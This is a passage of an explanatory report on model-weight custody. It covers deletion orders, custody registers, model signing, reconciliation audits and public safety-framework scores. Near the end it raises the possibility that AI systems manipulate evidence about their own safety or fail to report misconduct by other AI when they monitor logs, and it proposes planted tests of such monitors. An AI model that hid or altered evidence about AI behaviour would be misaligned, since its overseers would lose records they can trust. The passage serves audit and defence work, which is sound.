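| Distilled models | Delete them if the order covers indirect use of the data | Nobody recorded which model was the teacher |
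| Customers' copies | Stop renewing their keys and ask for written confirmation | A customer has a readable copy and refuses |

Models are hard to delete from backups because companies design backups to resist deletion. If the system keeps each backup for a year, the model will outlast a 90-day deletion deadline unless someone intervenes. Destroying the encryption key is the quickest solution, but it works only if the developer encrypted each model with a separate key, a choice it has to make years before anyone orders a deletion.

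The order may also cover distilled models. A student model trained on the deleted model's answers is not trained directly on the original data, but the developer used that data to make the teacher and the teacher to make the student, so the phrase "in whole or in part" can reasonably cover both. If an order left students out, a company could distil its model just before the deadline and delete only the original. A clear order would name distilled models and adapters and specify how many generations of descendants it covers.

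An order to delete a model binds the company that signed it, but may not bind customers who bought the model in good faith. The developer's contracts should therefore require customers to delete their copies if a regulator demands it, and should say who pays for a replacement. Neither the order nor these contract terms will remove published weights from circulation.

A duty to delete can conflict with a duty to preserve, as it did with OpenAI's chat logs. Before destroying anything, the developer has to check whether a court needs the model as evidence in another case. If so, the developer can leave one sealed copy with a neutral custodian and destroy the rest.

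#### Why it is hard to prove

In January 2022 Everalbum, by then called Paravision, reported to the FTC that it had deleted the models. Mintz treats this report as evidence that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms. The company may well have complied fully, but it confirmed the deletion itself and had the most to gain by keeping a copy.

Even an honest company can't be certain that it has deleted every copy of a model. Suppose it has 40 checkpoints and six tuned versions, each with one working copy and two backups, which makes 138 files. If it finds and destroys each file with 99% probability, independently of the others, the chance that none survives is 0.99<sup>138</sup>, or about 25%. Searching the company's disks for the files' fingerprints will find exact copies that the inventory missed, but not copies that somebody compressed or saved in another format, because those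 have different fingerprints.

Witnesses can watch a custodian destroy a key, and logs can record that a deletion command ran, but neither proves that no other copy exists. The developer can still make a hidden copy risky to use. Before deletion, an outside body can record the model's answers to several thousand secret questions. If a suspiciously similar model appears later, investigators can ask it the same questions and compare the answers. The developer could still use a hidden copy in private, because investigators would have no access to question it.

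## Checking that the rules are kept

A company that deletes a model can rarely prove it, because the evidence comes from its own records. Every other custody rule has the same difficulty. A policy may require two people to approve each request to open the weights while engineers use an old account that skips the approval, and an auditor couldn't detect this by reading the policy. She can check whether a rule works in practice by comparing records from separate systems and by trying to break the rule herself. For both, she needs a list of what the company should have.

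### The custody register

A custody register has a row for each copy of a model, because two copies of the same weights can be in different places and serve different purposes. These rows are illustrative:

| Copy | Fingerprint | Location | Custodian | Permitted uses | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights, working copy | 9f3a… | Customer service cluster | Head of inference | Answer customers' requests | When the model retires |
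| Final weights, backup | 9f3a…; encrypted file 27c0… | Offline vault | Two weight custodians | Restore a lost copy | Review every January |
| Checkpoint 31 | b81e… | Research cluster | Head of training | Approved measuring programs | September 30 |
| Version tuned for a bank | 4d77… | The bank's data centre | The bank's technical team | Run for the bank's staff | End of contract |
| Compressed test copy | e052… | Test server | Evaluation team | Look for bugs | After 30 days |

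The fingerprint, or hash, is a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing one of the billions of numbers in the weights produces a completely different string. An encrypted copy has its own fingerprint, so the register should record both fingerprints. The keeper of the vault can then check the backup without the decryption key.

A full register also names the accountable owner and the copy each version came from. Without a record of where versions came from, nobody could find all the descendants of a model that a regulator orders the company to destroy. The expiry date has to trigger an action, such as a message to the custodian and deletion a week later unless the owner renews the copy. Few people should be able to read the whole register, because it would help a thief find the copies.

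The EU's code of practice calls for a similar register, but the European Commission says that part of the code is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. A smaller developer with ten copies can keep its register in a spreadsheet.

### What a signature proves

Fingerprints reveal whether a file has changed, provided nobody has also changed the register. A digital signature protects the list of fingerprints. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes an open format for signing models this way. A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, the settings and the table that turns text into tokens. The signing program lists every file with its fingerprint and signs the list once. The recipient recomputes the fingerprints, compares them with the list and checks the signature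 with the signer's public key. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025.

A valid signature proves that the files haven't changed since someone with the secret key signed them. The format accepts keys that people generate for themselves, so the recipient also has to know from another source whose key it is.

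As with signed programs, the signature doesn't prove that the model is safe, because a saboteur may have altered the weights before the developer signed them. It also doesn't prove that the holder is allowed to have the file, because a stolen copy is identical to the original and passes the check. Sharif, who has drafted a standard for tracing models from training data to output, adds that signing stored files doesn't cover the model's answers or the origin of its training data. Checking the answers requires a separate method, such as inference verification.

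Signatures also don't carry over to altered versions. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification* states that each transformation of a model, including fine-tuning and compression, requires a new fingerprint and a new signature. Many people run compressed copies made by someone other than the developer. Whoever compressed the model can insert a hidden flaw and sign the result with their own key. That signature and the developer's signature on the original will both be valid, but neither shows that the compressed version is faithful to the original.

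A compressed model can be checked by repeating the compression and comparing fingerprints. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most-downloaded collections of compressed models in a popular format, of which 198 had usable files. None recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the compression from the record alone, partly because the format has no place to note the compiler and processor settings. By comparison, rebuild tests can reproduce over 96% of the software packages in Debian, a widely used version of Linux.

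In a trial on four of the collections, Liu and Tsai exactly recreated seven of eight compressed files after working out two settings that the publishers hadn't disclosed. A developer that records those settings in its register can easily check its own compressed copies. The check can confirm that nobody tampered with the model during compression, but it can't detect sabotage in the original model, which a faithful copy would reproduce.

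The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), an industry checklist, calls for developers to verify signatures whenever a model is transferred or a program loads it from storage. It also calls for recomputing checkpoints' fingerprints at least once a year and after any transfer. Yearly checks are lax for copies on connected machines. At 2 gigabytes a second, checking a one-terabyte file takes about eight minutes, so one machine could check 138 of them in less than a day.

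### Reconciling the records

Suppose that in July an auditor visits the company from the deletion example, which has 138 files, to check the previous three months. She uses reconciliation, which means comparing records that ought to agree and explaining every difference. She makes three comparisons.

#### The register and the disks

A scanning program looks for every large file that could contain weights, whatever its name, and finds 140. Of these, 137 match the register in both fingerprint and location, and the other three have no entry. One registered backup is missing.

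The missing backup was on a failed disk that a technician replaced. Nobody recorded that the old one was destroyed, which matters because specialists can often read a broken disk. The first unregistered file has the same fingerprint as checkpoint 31 and was left over from a move between storage systems. The second contains training data. The third has a fingerprint that does not appear in the register.

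The Cloud Security Alliance advises auditors to check a company's list of models against its training logs, code repositories and deployment systems. In this case, the training log shows that somebody started a six-hour fine-tuning job from checkpoint 31 on April 9, but the register lists no result for it. The third file is that result, a complete but unregistered checkpoint in an ordinary project folder.

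#### Approvals and actual reads

The approval system granted 212 requests to open weights, and the storage system logged 209 reads. Of those reads, 206 match an approval, and six approvals went unused. Two of the three unmatched reads came from the emergency account, and both have a written review. The third came 50 minutes after an approval had expired. The time limit evidently prevents new sessions but doesn't close open ones, so access can continue after an approval expires.

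The read that led to the unregistered checkpoint isn't among the three because the researcher who opened checkpoint 31 on April 9 had a valid approval to do so. The approval didn't cover saving a new version, but this comparison includes only reads, so an auditor who checked approvals alone would have found nothing wrong.

#### Departures and accounts

Eighteen people left during the quarter. The company closed 17 of their logins within an hour. The last took 12 days because it belonged to a contractor whose agency hadn't told anyone he had left. The researcher's login was among the 17, but her fine-tuning job had run under a service account, which is a login for a program, and in July that account can still read the folder. This is why the Cloud Security Alliance wants a company's list of identities to distinguish people, service accounts and AI agents.

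The checkpoint has had no custodian since she left. About 60 people could read the project folder, and the company kept no log of who did, because it didn't consider the folder sensitive. The company can delete the file and close the account, but it can't show that nobody copied the checkpoint. The lasting fix is to make the training system create a register entry before it saves any weights, and refuse to save them to any location not listed in that entry.

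#### Testing the checks themselves

The three comparisons have limits. A scan reaches only connected disks and can miss a file that somebody has encrypted or split into small pieces. The EU code therefore also calls for regular inspections of sensitive sites for unauthorised people and devices, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Separation of duties also matters, because agreement between the register, the storage log and the list of accounts proves very little if one administrator can edit all three. For the same reason, the auditor should extract the data herself instead of accepting a spreadsheet.

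A program can match all 212 approvals with reads, but a person has to judge whether the stated reasons were good. Reviewing a small sample of them gives weak evidence. If four of the 212 approvals were improper, a random sample of 25 would have a 40% chance of including at least one, compared with 92% for a sample of 100.

Planting a problem is often more informative. The auditor can put a harmless file that resembles a checkpoint in an ordinary folder and count the days until someone asks about it. With the board's permission, she can also send the custodians 20 access requests that give bad reasons. If they refuse all 20, she can be 95% confident that they wrongly approve fewer than about one in seven such requests. That rate would still allow many mistakes, but an audit that only confirms that an approval form exists gives no estimate of the error rate.

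### Measures worth tracking

A board can't read every approval, so it needs a few numbers. Each of these is useful, and each can look good for a bad reason:

| Measure | Why it is useful | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| People with standing access | Counts accounts that a thief could use at any time | Falls if people share an account, or if nobody counts service accounts |
| Open exceptions | Shows where the rules don't apply | Falls if staff stop recording exceptions; one exception may cover a whole data centre |
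| Approval time | Long waits tempt people to work around the rules | A very short time may mean that nobody reads the requests |
| Refusal rate | Some refusals suggest that approvers are checking | Zero may mean careful requests or careless approvers; a high rate may mean confusing rules |
| Time to revoke access | Shows how long a former employee could still get in | An average hides the worst case; a closed login may leave keys that still work |
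| Copies without an owner | Finds files that nobody is protecting | Falls to zero if somebody assigns them all to the head of security |

In the example, the typical departing employee lost access within an hour. If the 17 prompt closures took an hour each, the contractor raises the average to about 17 hours. Neither figure shows the contractor's 12-day delay, so the board should see the longest delay as well as the typical one. None of these figures includes the service account, which would be included only if someone counted programs as well as people.

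Targets make these problems worse. A manager whose bonus depends on fewer exceptions can meet the target by fixing the underlying faults or by combining ten exceptions into one. Reading the measures together helps. Fast approvals are reassuring if custodians also catch planted requests, as is a drop in the number of ownerless copies if the scans cover more disks than before.

A check that finds nothing is especially hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that the company reviewed a sample of the data and rewards used in the later stages of training to see whether they fitted its published principles for Claude. The review found nothing that existing checks had missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. The data may well have been fine, but planting known problems in the sample would have shown whether the review could find them. Anthropic has better evidence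 about another check. While building its prototype for inference verification, it began signing the text that its models produce internally. The signatures have already exposed one rare and harmless fault, which shows that the check can detect at least some errors.

### What outsiders can see

The public can't scan a developer's disks or read its approval logs, so it has to rely mostly on what companies promise. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) assessed those promises for the research organisation SaferAI. They examined the safety frameworks that twelve companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul, and scored each from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Vague wording such as "may consider" scored lower than a firm commitment. One researcher scored each criterion,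 and two others reviewed all the scores. The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

Scores varied widely on containment, which here means security against a model being stolen or escaping. Amazon got 74% for nearly three pages of detail, which named specific encryption standards. Microsoft got 49%, Anthropic and OpenAI 40% each, and Meta 10%. Naver and xAI got 0%. xAI's score was 0% because it wrote only that it had adopted appropriate security standards.

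The companies did worse at showing that their measures are sufficient. Amazon led again with 50%, because it uses mathematical proofs to verify some of its controls. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got 25% for testing theirs, and the other eight got 10% or less. No company scored above 25% for having outsiders verify that its containment is good enough. A company can therefore list encryption, access reviews and simulated attacks in its framework without arguing that together they would stop the attackers it names there.

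Oversight of the frameworks was also weak. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for internal audit. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for external audit because it promised an annual one. The assessment discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework.

Stelling and colleagues scored the companies' written frameworks, so Amazon's lead doesn't mean that its weights are safer than Google DeepMind's. A company with excellent security would do badly if its framework were short, and could do well by making detailed promises even if it broke them. They mention that xAI released Grok 4 without the safety document it had promised. They also deliberately chose an ambitious standard, under which a company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would get only 54%. The low scores are good evidence that outsiders can't judge these companies' security from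 their frameworks, but much weaker evidence that the security is bad.

#### Anthropic's audits

Anthropic has published details about its security beyond those in its framework. In its May 2025 account of the ASL-3 protections, it mentioned over 100 new controls. Outside auditors had reviewed the initial design and suggested important improvements. Anthropic also hires specialists who regularly simulate attacks on the company. It holds several security certifications, including SOC 2 Type 2, for which an auditor examines whether controls exist and whether they worked over a period of time. About 5.2% of employees worked on security, just above the 5% minimum Anthropic had expected to need.

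This account shows that people checked the controls but gives little detail about what they found. Anthropic didn't publish the auditors' findings, the number of open exceptions, or how close the simulated attackers came to the weights. Certifications measure a company against general standards, so they are weak evidence of whether a corporate espionage team could steal a model. The share of staff in security roles measures only effort. The account counters the charge that nobody tests the controls, but not the finding that companies don't show their controls to be sufficient.

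#### Logging everything

Anthropic plans to keep central records of all critical AI development work and have AI search them, which could supply better evidence. With these records, the company could find an unregistered checkpoint the day someone made it instead of three months later. Anthropic aims to move towards this by January 1, 2027, and had not yet met the goal in October 2026.

The records will describe how Anthropic trains its models and what each employee does at work. Spies will want them and staff will worry about them, so they will need their own custody rules. In its policy, Anthropic recommends that once AI does much of the research, developers consider that AI systems may have manipulated key evidence about their own safety. There is the same reason to suspect an AI that searches the logs for misconduct by AI. The developer can keep the logs where neither the models nor their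 administrators can alter them, have people check a sample, and plant examples of misconduct to see whether the searching model reports them.

### How much to publish

Publishing some evidence of good security would help an attacker. A list of open exceptions shows where the weak points are, and a thief who knows the exact egress limit can move data out slowly enough to stay under it. Anthropic gives this as one reason for removing passages from its public roadmap. But companies can also use secrecy to hide poor security, and a reader can't tell whether a passage was removed for that reason or to keep it from attackers.

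Much of what the public needs to know is fairly safe to publish. A developer could publish the date and scope of its last audit, the auditor's name, the longest time it took to close a former employee's account, and the share of planted requests that custodians refused. These details would show whether the rules work without revealing where the weights are or who guards them. A bad figure might encourage an attacker, so the developer could wait a few months and publish it after fixing the fault.

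When facts are too sensitive to publish, a developer can show them to an outside reviewer who publishes a judgement. Anthropic's policy now requires it to give at least one outside reviewer a nearly complete version of a regular risk report if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice. Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days, including on whether the omissions were reasonable. It doesn't restrict what the reviewer may publish, except for confidential details. This improves on the frameworks in the SaferAI assessment, none of which promised outside evaluators such freedom.

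The review is mandatory only under those conditions, and Anthropic's leaders and the trust decide whether the omissions are important enough. A separate outside review happens about once a year, but it covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a company that followed every step could pass with defences that don't work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, adds that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so it ultimately depends on trust in the company.

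Anthropic has also committed to embedding independent evaluators and giving them deeper access to its models and internal information than outsiders usually get. It set itself a deadline of December 15, 2026 to propose how governments could support such access, including who should pay the evaluators. An evaluator who works inside a company for months could check the register against the disks herself, if the company lets her see both.
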